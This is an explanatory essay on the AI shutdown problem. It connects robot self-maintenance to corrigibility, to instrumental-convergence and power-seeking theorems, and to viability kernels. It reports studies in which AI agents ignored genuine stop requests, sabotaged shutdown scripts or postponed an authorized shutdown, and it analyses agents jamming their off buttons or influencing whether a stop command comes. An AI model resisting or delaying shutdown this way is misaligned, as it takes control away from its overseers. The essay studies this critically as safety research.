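# Self-maintenance without self-preservation: viability kernels, ultrastable systems and corrigibility

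## Keeping a machine running versus wanting it to continue

Self-maintenance means acting to keep one's own working variables, such as charge or temperature, within the range needed to operate. A robot does this when it drives back to its dock with a low battery. Engineers have built such machines for about sixty years. The Johns Hopkins Beast, a 1960s automaton with a few dozen transistors and no computer, wandered the corridors of the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, looking for black wall outlets and plugging itself in. The Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot that the Chinese company UBTech introduced in 2025, swaps its own battery and can work almost continuously, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

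Self-preservation, by contrast, means acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown or replacement, whatever the motive. The wording follows *SURVAIVAL*, a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) of how AI agents handle decisions about themselves. Their definition also includes resistance to restriction and retraining. They make no claim about intent, and treat any reason the agent gives as separate information. They exclude some behavior that looks similar, such as checking the facts before acting, or doing poor work across the whole task.

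The same movement can be self-maintenance or self-preservation. A robot that rolls to its dock when its battery is low is maintaining itself. If its operator has just told it to stop, and it rolls to the dock anyway so that it has charge for the afternoon, it is delaying a shutdown. The movement and battery level are the same in both cases, and the difference is the operator's command. The problem is whether a designer can specify the first behavior without also producing the second, so that the agent never ranks its own continuation above an authorized shutdown.

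### The command and its channel

An authorized shutdown is a stop command from a person entitled to give it. That entitlement matters in practice, as *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found by inserting stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work. In one set of runs, the models could not check who sent a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of the genuine requests on a set of command-line tasks, but it also halted on 26 of 32 fake ones planted in files and query results. Qwen 3.8 27B halted on none of the fakes but ignored 47.5% of the genuine requests. When the researchers gave the models a way to verify a signature, Qwen ignored only 11.7% of the genuine requests. Readiness to stop therefore differs from obedience to the right person, and an agent that cannot check who sent a request may gain one at the expense of the other.

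The shutdown channel is everything the command depends on: the button, the signal, the person's information and the agent's response. It includes the person's information because an operator who has received a false report that all is well will not press the button, even if it works. *Human Control* (2023) formalises a similar idea as "shutdown instructability", a variant of the corrigibility discussed below. It requires the agent to be obedient and cautious, and the human to be vigilant (roughly, to ask for a stop when one is needed). Obedience requires only that the agent understand what shutdown is. Vigilance and caution are harder to define because their definitions refer to what the human really values.

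### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary in the formal arguments about shutdown comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent (whatever does the choosing) faces a *state*, a description of the situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

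The setup is a *Markov decision process* if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The state therefore has to record any past event that still matters, such as somebody jamming a button an hour ago.

One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go home to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and a person has to rescue it. The robot has no rule requiring it to recharge, but the best policy includes recharging if searching on a low battery is risky enough.

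Best here means best over the long run, so the agent maximizes the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards. It usually *discounts* later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of the next three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and a reward of 1 on every step forever gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An ending in this scheme is a state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward from then on.

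This vocabulary has no term for a self. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. By the same rule, the battery is also part of the environment. Its charge and the position of the off switch are both just variables in the state.

### Survival as an end, as a means, and as an appearance

With rewards and discounting in hand, it is possible to say what "wanting to continue" might mean. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, defines two types of agent. Type A chooses its policy to maximize the expected value of

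Σ γᵗ · 1[alive at t],

where the last factor is 1 while the agent exists and 0 afterwards. Type B maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ · rₜ, where rₜ is the reward for something else, cans for instance, and it survives because surviving helps to collect more. Type A values continuation for its own sake and Type B as a means.

The mathematical difference is small, since Type A is the case in which the reward is one point per step alive. Rewards close to that are common. Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for each step on which a moving cart keeps a pole upright, and an agent trained on that reward collects more the longer the trial lasts, although its designer was thinking about the pole. The difference matters more for correcting an agent, because a designer can delete a survival term from the objective, but Type B has no such term. By a well-known argument, most goals favor survival indirectly,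 as in Type B. Altman adds that the two types can behave indistinguishably in most environments, so watching an agent will often not reveal its type.

Some systems only behave as if they valued continuing to run. The Beast's circuits linked sensors to motors, and nothing in them represented a future in which it was still running. Language models can give the same appearance for a different reason. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argue that a chatbot which pleads for its life is best understood as playing a human-like character with a survival instinct that the chatbot itself lacks. That is a reason not to take the pleading literally, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, a chatbot with tools can do real damage by playing the part.

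It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model values its survival as a means to a goal or only appears to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, examined a test in which models solving maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and some sabotaged the shutdown script. They read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority. They attribute the behaviour to confusion about instructions rather than a survival drive, though they do not rule out such a drive. A reader replied under the post that a model that blocks a shutdown to finish a task is valuing survival as a means. The reply seems right about that one task, but the experiment does count against a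 standing motive that the model would carry into other settings and act on despite a clear order.

### Corrigibility and five tests

The property a designer wants here is usually called corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. The paper gives four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so any system it builds must also be corrigible.

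To make the problem tractable, they reduce it to an agent with a single shutdown button and look for a suitable utility function, a rule that scores outcomes and whose expected score the agent maximizes. The function should give the agent reason to shut down after the button is pressed, but no reason to prevent or cause a press. It should favor building other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. None of the candidates they examine meets all of these requirements. One of the candidates that fail is utility indifference, a correction that makes the pressed and unpressed outcomes equally good for the agent.

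All of these demands concern incentives, not only conduct. Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, but found this unsatisfactory because an agent that still gains from deceiving its programmers has reason to search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues would object to the search even if it never succeeded.

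Five tests for a self-maintaining agent follow from the two lists, with one addition:

1. The agent maintains itself. The 2015 paper makes no such demand. It comes from the present problem, where a machine that cannot keep itself running is no use to anyone.
2. The agent stops on command. This is the requirement to tolerate being turned off.
3. The agent does not influence whether the command comes. This combines the ban on manipulation with the two demands about preventing and causing a press.
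4. The agent keeps the shutdown channel working. Repairing or reporting a broken button belongs here, and so does building only machines that also stop.
5. The agent does useful work, which is the normal goal of the 2015 model.

The ban on influence is the most contested of the five. Soares and colleagues ban causing a press of the shutdown button because an agent that scores too well when shut down might do deliberate harm to provoke one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops that half of the ban because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. Both concerns can be met if honest reporting is exempt. Truthfully reporting a fault will often lead to a press, and it would be perverse to fail an agent for that. The test should catch influence by deceit, obstruction or provocation.

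### Why the tests pull against each other

It is easy to pass any one of the five tests by failing others, but hard to pass all five at once. A robot with a flat battery, for example, never deceives anybody or resists a command, but it also does nothing.

Self-maintenance conflicts with shutdown if the designer writes it as a rule that the machine must stay operational. Under such a rule, the machine has the same kind of reason to avert a press of the stop button as to avert an empty battery. Exempting shutdown from the rule requires defining shutdown, which is hard. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Cutting all control of its heavy machinery as soon as the shutdown signal arrives could endanger people nearby, while taking down what it has built could require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. Some self-maintenance after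 the command may therefore be legitimate, but it is hard to say how much. Kimi K3, one of the models Biyani and colleagues tested, verified that a stop request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. A human colleague might well have done the same, but the model had no authority to delay the shutdown.

Maintaining the shutdown channel takes time and effort that an agent could put into its work. Soares and colleagues identify this tension but do not know how much an agent should give up to preserve its own shutdown behavior. The agent should not give this absolute priority, because it would then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

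Maintaining the shutdown channel also changes the probability that the button is pressed. Fixing a broken button raises it. Taking extra care that a new subordinate machine obeys shutdown commands may lower it by reassuring the programmers, and Soares and colleagues accept that this need not be manipulation. A formal test based only on the probability of a press could not be used to distinguish such maintenance from the manipulation it is meant to exclude.

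Thorstad argues that some technical solutions also carry a high "safety tax" in lost work, because an agent trained to have no preference about how long it runs gives up whatever it could have achieved by running longer. He doubts that existing arguments show the danger to be large enough to justify this loss. His objection concerns how likely serious resistance is and does not remove the conflict between the tests.

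### A robot with five levels of charge

These conflicts already appear in a very small example. A robot has a battery whose charge takes the whole-number values from 0 to 4, and it is always in one of two places, a worksite or a dock. Its actions are these:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Work (at the worksite) | Uses 1 charge |
| Travel to the other place | Uses 1 charge |
| Charge (at the dock) | Adds 2 charge, up to the maximum of 4 |
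| Jam the off button | Uses 1 charge; later presses have no effect |

The robot fails if its charge reaches 0. An authorized person may press the off button after any action, so a full description of the state must record the robot's charge and place, whether it is on, and whether the button still works. A robot that someone has switched off has not failed, even though it stands still like one at charge 0.

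For this robot, maintaining itself means never letting the charge reach 0, and useful work means getting back to the worksite and working there. Stopping on command means taking no further action after the button is pressed. The robot can interfere with the button only by jamming, which both keeps the command from arriving and breaks the channel. Jamming also uses battery charge, so to stay on against orders the robot would drain the same charge that keeps it working.

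## Why most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown

A robot rewarded only for the work it does has a reason to jam its off button, because it can't work once it is off. The same goes for almost any other task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find some of the same means useful. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's list of shared means includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

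### The argument in words

Thorstad sets out the argument for shutdown in steps. With one unstated step added (the third), it runs roughly as follows:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to act to continue existing.
3. Shutdown ends the agent's existence, or at least its ability to act.
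4. So agents with those goals are likely to avoid shutdown.

The weak point is the move from 1 to 2. Premise 1 is about what would help a single goal, but step 2 is about what an agent will do, and an agent may have many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his aims. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent could find survival useful but still accept shutdown because it cares about its operator's wishes. To get from 1 to 2, a defender of the argument would have to say what else the agent values and how it weighs its goals against each other.

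Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger conclusion, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His objection is strongest against that conclusion, because very few agents who want money or security would disempower humanity to get them. But a robot can fail the third of the five tests with only a slight preference for staying on and an easy way to act on it.

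Sharadin criticizes Premise 1 in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He points out that the argument relies on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he argues that neither of the two kinds of account he considers, one based on probability and one on fit, supports the dangerous form of convergence. For a robot collecting cans, the premise seems safe enough on any ordinary reading, since a robot that is off collects none. The premise is less clearly true for goals that somebody else could achieve just as well once the agent is gone.

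Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute a different item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, this weakens the case that agents will resist retraining. It does less to weaken the case that they will resist shutdown, because an agent that is about to be switched off still has its goal while it decides what to do.

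### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced "a wide range of goals" with reward functions they could count. Using Markov decision processes, they held the environment fixed and asked which actions are optimal as the rewards vary.

A three-state version of the robot shows the idea. Ignore the battery, and suppose the robot chooses once and for all between being off, staying at the dock and staying at the worksite. It then collects that state's reward on every step forever. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six ways to assign them:

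| Off | Dock | Worksite | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Dock |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Dock |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Worksite |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Worksite |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases only because there are two ways of being on and one of being off. With 99 ways of being on, being off would be best in one case in a hundred.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes off the best choice, exchanging the rewards of off and the dock makes the dock best. Every assignment that favors shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favors staying on. "Most" in the theorem means that, across all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many results favor the option-preserving choice as favor the alternative.

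Turner and colleagues prove two main versions. One holds at every discount rate but requires a strict symmetry, in which the futures available after one action include a relabeled copy of those available after the other. The other version needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximize average reward per step, the limiting case as agents discount future reward less and less. Such agents tend not to settle forever in any given state where they could stay. They may pass through most such states on the way to a better one, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room, but they can't leave shutdown, so they tend to avoid it altogether. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favor not dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

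The paper defines *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measures it by averaging the best achievable return over many reward functions, with adjustments for discounting and for the reward of the starting state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment Turner and colleagues construct, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time.

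It is less clear what the count predicts, because, as Thorstad objects, an agent maximizes its own rewards and not shuffled versions of them. A robot with the rewards in the top row of the table does best when off, whatever the other five rows contain. Those rows matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It is not mere luck that this person lacks the reverse values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some assignments likelier than others, but add that a function that gives no incentive to seek power may be hard to find.

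Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions then favor Dreamland. Similarly, if the three-state robot has five off states that differ only in the color of a small light, being off is best for 5/7 of the assignments, although nothing important about the switch has changed. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the shutdown problem or, as seems right, a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland's states about equally, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behavior.

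That is a serious objection to treating the fraction as a probability, but the simpler worry remains because people do not assign rewards at random. They usually reward work, which a robot cannot do while it is switched off.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe weakly at best. The third bias is still relevant to shutdown, since an agent that is off has no later choices. But Gallow also argues, as Thorstad reports, that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, for example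 by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of doubt. They compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, and regard the exact strength of convergence arguments as still under investigation.

### Goals that fit the training

These results all concern optimal policies, and a trained system may not have one. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not in general optimize reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies that caution to the whole family of theorems. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to cover trained agents by asking which goals are compatible with their training.

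"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that training gives the agent a goal, meaning a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. A goal is *training-compatible* if the agent's behavior in training is optimal for it. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

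Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, and it never visited any of the states ahead of it during training. Some of these states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Krakovna and Kramar then swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent's goal gives a reward of 12 for shutting down and 1 for each step at the dock. The agent receives the shutdown reward once in this model, whereas it received it forever in Turner and colleagues' version. Staying at the dock forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and staying at the dock worth 120, so the agent stays on. The swap reverses the agent's choice in this way whenever the agent can visit the recurrent state often enough for its discounted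 number of visits to exceed 1. This is because a goal that favors shutdown must give shutdown a higher reward than the recurrent state, and the swap moves that reward to a state where the agent can receive it repeatedly.

The swapped goal is still training-compatible, because the agent saw neither state in training. If there are n suitable recurrent states, swapping turns each goal that favors shutdown into n goals that do not, and no two goals that favor shutdown produce the same one. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown, which is two-thirds for two recurrent states and 90% for nine. A higher discount rate can only increase n, because it makes later visits count for more.

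To turn this fraction into a prediction about behavior, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, as are their assumptions of nonnegative rewards, a finite number of states and a complete break between the training states and the new ones. Thorstad finds equal likelihood implausible because it would mean that an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes had learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Modern systems learn features such as "theft" that carry over across cases, and by the same reasoning they could learn that one should honor shutdown requests.

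I̶t is a good objection, and it changes the question from how many goals are compatible to what training teaches about shutdown.

Thorstad grants that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. Shutdown experiments on language models can test how well such training generalizes. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) assumes an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behavior is.

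### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley does without random goals and derives an agent's behavior from the structure of its preferences. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can do one of three things: leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The choice affects only the probability of a press. Say this is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. A *lottery* here is a set of possible courses of events with a probability for each. The theorem has six conditions:

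1. *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
2. *Backward Induction.* The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses those predictions to evaluate its present actions.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* If two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them.
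4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between prospects that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
5. *Transitivity.* If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
6. *Better Chances.* The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

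An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. In outline, the proof is that under conditions 3 and 4 the agent gives no weight to the act of manipulation itself, so only the odds matter. Preventing a press raises the chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, and by Better Chances an agent that prefers staying on must prefer the higher chance.

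An agent with no preference either way escapes this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that few useful agents will be like this. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds *Completeness*, which means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Any improvement to one of two equally valued lotteries therefore creates a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

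The First Theorem also assumes that manipulation is free, whereas the robot pays 1 charge to jam its button. The Third Theorem deals with costs. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, which is a modest degree of patience. It then prefers the first of these runs to the second:

- 0 facts, then 101 facts, then shutdown
- 50 facts, then 0 facts, then shutdown
- 50 facts, then shutdown

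If an empty step makes no difference to the agent, it is indifferent between the last two runs. By Transitivity it prefers the first run to the last, so it would give up 50 facts to postpone shutdown by one step. In general, an agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and a condition that only utilities and the time of shutdown matter will sometimes give up utility to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. Making the agent less patient therefore reduces its incentive to manipulate the button, but also makes it less useful, since an agent with no patience would care only about the next step.

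Thornley uses the theorems as a guide to possible solutions. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer must make it violate at least one condition. An agent that violates Backward Induction cannot think one step ahead. Training an agent to be averse to manipulation would violate condition 3, but trainers can penalize only the methods they think of, and the aversion might fail when the stakes are high enough. Thornley went on to explore dropping Completeness, which is the basis of the later POST proposal.

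Thorstad replies that the First Theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but that preference changes when he tells it to drop the thing. A request could change an artificial agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so the agent may expect a worse outcome from staying on. Second, an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and defying a request, so condition 3 fails.

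Both effects depend on what the agent values. An agent that cares about harm to people would take an operator's alarm as a sign that something is wrong, but an agent that cares only about cans would learn from it mainly that its can collecting is at risk. Thorstad accepts that his argument does not apply to agents unconcerned with human preferences, but says that those who expect such agents need to defend the assumption. He also has the human speak first and the agent then decide about the button, but an agent that looks ahead can act before anyone speaks. A dog that always drops its food on command may still learn to eat out of earshot. Conditional obedience therefore ensures that an agent stops on command, the second of the five tests, but not that it leaves the command itself alone, the third.

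### When staying in range is the whole aim

The critics' arguments mostly concern agents with rich goals, shaped by training that taught them something about people. They apply less to an agent whose only standing aim is to keep its own variables in range, such as a robot with the single rule that its charge must never reach 0. The robot has no other goal that could outweigh this one, and its designer wrote the goal down, so nobody has to estimate which goal it is likely to have. A request to stop may be excellent evidence that the robot is doing damage, but its rule gives it no reason to stop unless the damage affects its charge.

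For an agent whose goal is to keep its own charge in range while it runs, survival is close to the aim itself, because no other robot can take over that job. A robot that collects cans, by contrast, stays on in order to collect more of them, and could in principle accept shutdown if another robot took over the collecting.

A robot switched off at charge 3 still has a charge of 3, at least until the battery leaks, so being switched off is not the same as leaving the range. If the designer counts being off as a failure, because the rule requires a working robot, then the robot prefers the button unpressed. Under Thornley's conditions it will try to prevent a press when it gives up nothing by doing so, and it may try even when it has to give something up. If being off counts as in range, the preference can reverse. A robot that risks a flat battery while working is safer switched off, and the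 First Theorem then predicts that it will try to cause a press. The robot is indifferent only when both outcomes are equally good, for instance when it is certain to stay in range either way.

This reasoning applies only to agents that compare futures. The Johns Hopkins Beast found its wall outlets without predicting anything, so it did not satisfy Backward Induction, and the theorem gives no reason to think it would have guarded an off switch.

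## Viability kernels: computing when an agent can keep itself going

Whether a machine can keep itself running depends on its state, its available actions and their effects, not on what it prefers. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his colleagues developed *viability theory*, a branch of mathematics that studies from which states a system can stay within given limits and what it must do to stay there.

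Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date the field to 1976 and an attempt to express the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* mathematically. Chance became the set of directions in which a system may move at each moment, and necessity became the requirement that it always stay within its limits. They connect the idea with biology, particularly Walter Cannon's concept of homeostasis, by which the body keeps its internal conditions steady. Aubin (1991), in *Outline of the Book*, credits the earliest theorem to Nagumo, who proved it in 1942 for ordinary differential equations.

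A designer who uses optimal control picks the path with the best total score over the whole future. Aubin and colleagues treat this as only one way to select a path, and often a poor description of living things, which can be short-sighted, opportunistic or lazy. They first work out which paths stay within the limits, without choosing the best one. This suits the present problem because a designer can find out what self-maintenance requires before giving the agent anything to maximize.

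### Limits, directions and the kernel

Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, for instance a robot's position and charge. In state x the system can choose a control u from a set U(x), and its state then changes at the rate f(x, u). Collecting the rates for all the available controls gives a set, F(x) = {f(x, u) : u ∈ U(x)}. The system obeys the *differential inclusion*

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)).

At each moment, the state changes at one of the rates in F. A differential equation gives each state one rate, while an inclusion can allow many, so one starting point may have many possible futures.

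The *constraint set* K contains the states in which the system is required to stay. A path is *viable* if x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0. The *viability kernel* is then

Viab(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : at least one path from x₀ stays in K forever}.

A designer chooses K, but the kernel depends on both K and the dynamics. It may be all of K, part of it or empty. A robot that is inside K but outside the kernel has not failed yet, but it will, whatever it does.

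The *regulation map* lists the choices that keep the system in the kernel. It is simplest in discrete time, where an action u takes state x to a new state φ(x, u):

R(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : φ(x, u) ∈ Viab(K)}.

Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, proves that a discrete-time system that always chooses its actions from this map never leaves the kernel. The map is also the most permissive rule with that property, because any action outside the map would take the system out of the kernel. In continuous time, a system that follows the map can still leave the kernel.

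### Checking the edge

A set K is viable if it equals its own kernel, so that the system can stay in K from every state in it. Testing this directly would mean examining infinitely long futures. The *tangency condition* replaces that with a check on the present moment:

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K.

Here T_K(x) is the *contingent cone*, the set of directions v for which the lower limit of d(x + hv, K)/h is zero as h shrinks to zero, where d is the distance to K. Some arbitrarily short steps in such a direction land in K or miss it by a distance that is tiny compared with the step. The condition requires at least one such direction to be available in every state.

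Every direction qualifies in the interior of K, so the condition only needs checking at the boundary. Suppose K is the set of charges between 1 and 4. At charge 1, a rate of −1 puts the charge a distance h outside K after time h. The ratio of distance to time stays at 1 as h shrinks, so this rate fails. Rates of zero or above pass, and the system must have at least one of them available at charge 1.

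Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, shows that, under some assumptions about F, a closed set K is viable exactly when it meets the tangency condition. These assumptions are that the rates don't grow too fast as the state grows, that F doesn't jump to entirely different values nearby, and that each F(x) is bounded, closed and convex, so that it contains every average of its rates. In Aubin's example of what goes wrong without convexity, a point on the interval from −1 to 1 moves toward zero at speed 1 from either side, and at zero its rate may be −1 or +1 but nothing between. Every state meets the tangency condition, but no path can start at zero, because a step in either direction leads to a state whose rate points back toward zero. Adding the intermediate rates solves the problem by letting the point rest at zero.

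When K is not viable, the kernel is the largest closed part of it that passes the same test. For example, a robot in a long corridor with a dock at one end uses 1 unit of charge an hour whether or not it moves, drives at most 1 unit of distance an hour, and must keep its charge at 1 or more. At distance 2 with charge 1, it can only lose charge, so K fails the test there. The kernel consists of the states where the charge is at least 1 plus the distance to the dock. On the edge of the kernel, say at distance 2 with charge 3, the robot must drive to the dock at full speed, even though its charge is still well above the limit.

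### Deleting states until nothing changes

For a system with finitely many states there is a short algorithm, a version of one that Patrick Saint-Pierre devised:

1. Start with all the states in K.
2. Delete every state that has no action leading to a state still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

In symbols, K₀ = K, and Kₙ₊₁ contains the states x in Kₙ for which φ(x, u) ∈ Kₙ for some available action u.

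We can use the robot with five charge levels as a convenient test case, leaving out its off button for now. K excludes charge 0, so its 8 states are charge 1 to 4 at the worksite and charge 1 to 4 at the dock.

On the first pass, the algorithm deletes the worksite with charge 1, because either working there or traveling to the dock would bring the charge to 0. Every other state has an action that keeps the robot in K. At the worksite with charge 2, for example, the robot can work and drop to charge 1, or travel and arrive at the dock with charge 1.

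The second pass uses the smaller set. Working at charge 2 now leads to a deleted state, but traveling does not, because a robot at the dock with charge 1 can recharge. No state loses its last option, so the algorithm stops with a kernel of 7 states. The regulation map is:

| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Worksite, charge 2 | Travel |
| Worksite, charge 3 | Work, travel |
| Worksite, charge 4 | Work, travel |
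| Dock, charge 1 | Charge |
| Dock, charge 2 | Charge |
| Dock, charge 3 | Charge, travel |
| Dock, charge 4 | Charge, travel |

The map is stricter than a rule against a flat battery, as the entry for the dock with charge 2 shows. Traveling from there would bring the robot to the worksite with charge 1. That state is still in K, but the robot would fail on its next action.

The algorithm never deletes a state in the kernel, because such a state has a path that stays in the kernel. Every state that remains at the end is in the kernel, because it has an action leading to a remaining state, which has such an action too, and so on forever. Each pass except the last removes at least one state, so a set of 8 states needs at most 9 passes. The algorithm can therefore determine in a finite number of steps whether an agent can stay within its limits forever. Simulation cannot do that, as Aubin points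 out, because a simulated run that has stayed within its limits for a million steps may leave them on the next.

Stopping the algorithm early is unsafe because the set after n passes contains the states from which the robot can last at least n more steps, which may include some from which it can't keep going forever. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes these intermediate sets as approximations from above. Any smaller set that the system can stay in forever is an approximation from below, such as the dock with charge 4, where the robot could keep charging.

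### Targets and disturbances

Several related sets differ from the kernel in what the system must achieve and in whether at least one choice must achieve it or every choice must. A *target* C is a set of states inside K that the system should reach. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the system but the agent does not choose. Aubin calls disturbances "tyches", after the Greek word for chance, and does not assign them probabilities.

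| Set | Agent's choices | Disturbances | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel | At least one course of action | None | Stay in K forever |
| Capture basin of C | At least one course of action | None | Reach C in finite time, staying in K on the way |
| Viability kernel with target C | At least one course of action | None | Stay in K forever, or until reaching C |
| Invariance kernel | Every course of action, if the agent has a choice | All | Stay in K forever |
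| Guaranteed kernel | At least one way of choosing | All | Stay in K forever |

A *capture basin* can be larger or smaller than the viability kernel. If the target is the worksite with charge 1, the robot's capture basin contains all 8 states of K, including the target, which is outside the kernel. This is because the robot only has to reach the target, regardless of what happens afterward. If the target is the worksite with charge 4, the basin contains only that state, because a robot that leaves the dock fully charged arrives with charge 3.

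The *viability kernel with target* contains the states from which the system can either stay in K forever or stay in K until it reaches the target. For the worksite with charge 4 it has 7 states, because the robot may stay in K forever without arriving. Aubin proves that this set is always the union of the capture basin and the set of states from which the system can stay forever in the part of K outside the target. The distinction will matter for shutdown, which a designer can treat as a failure, an acceptable state or a target.

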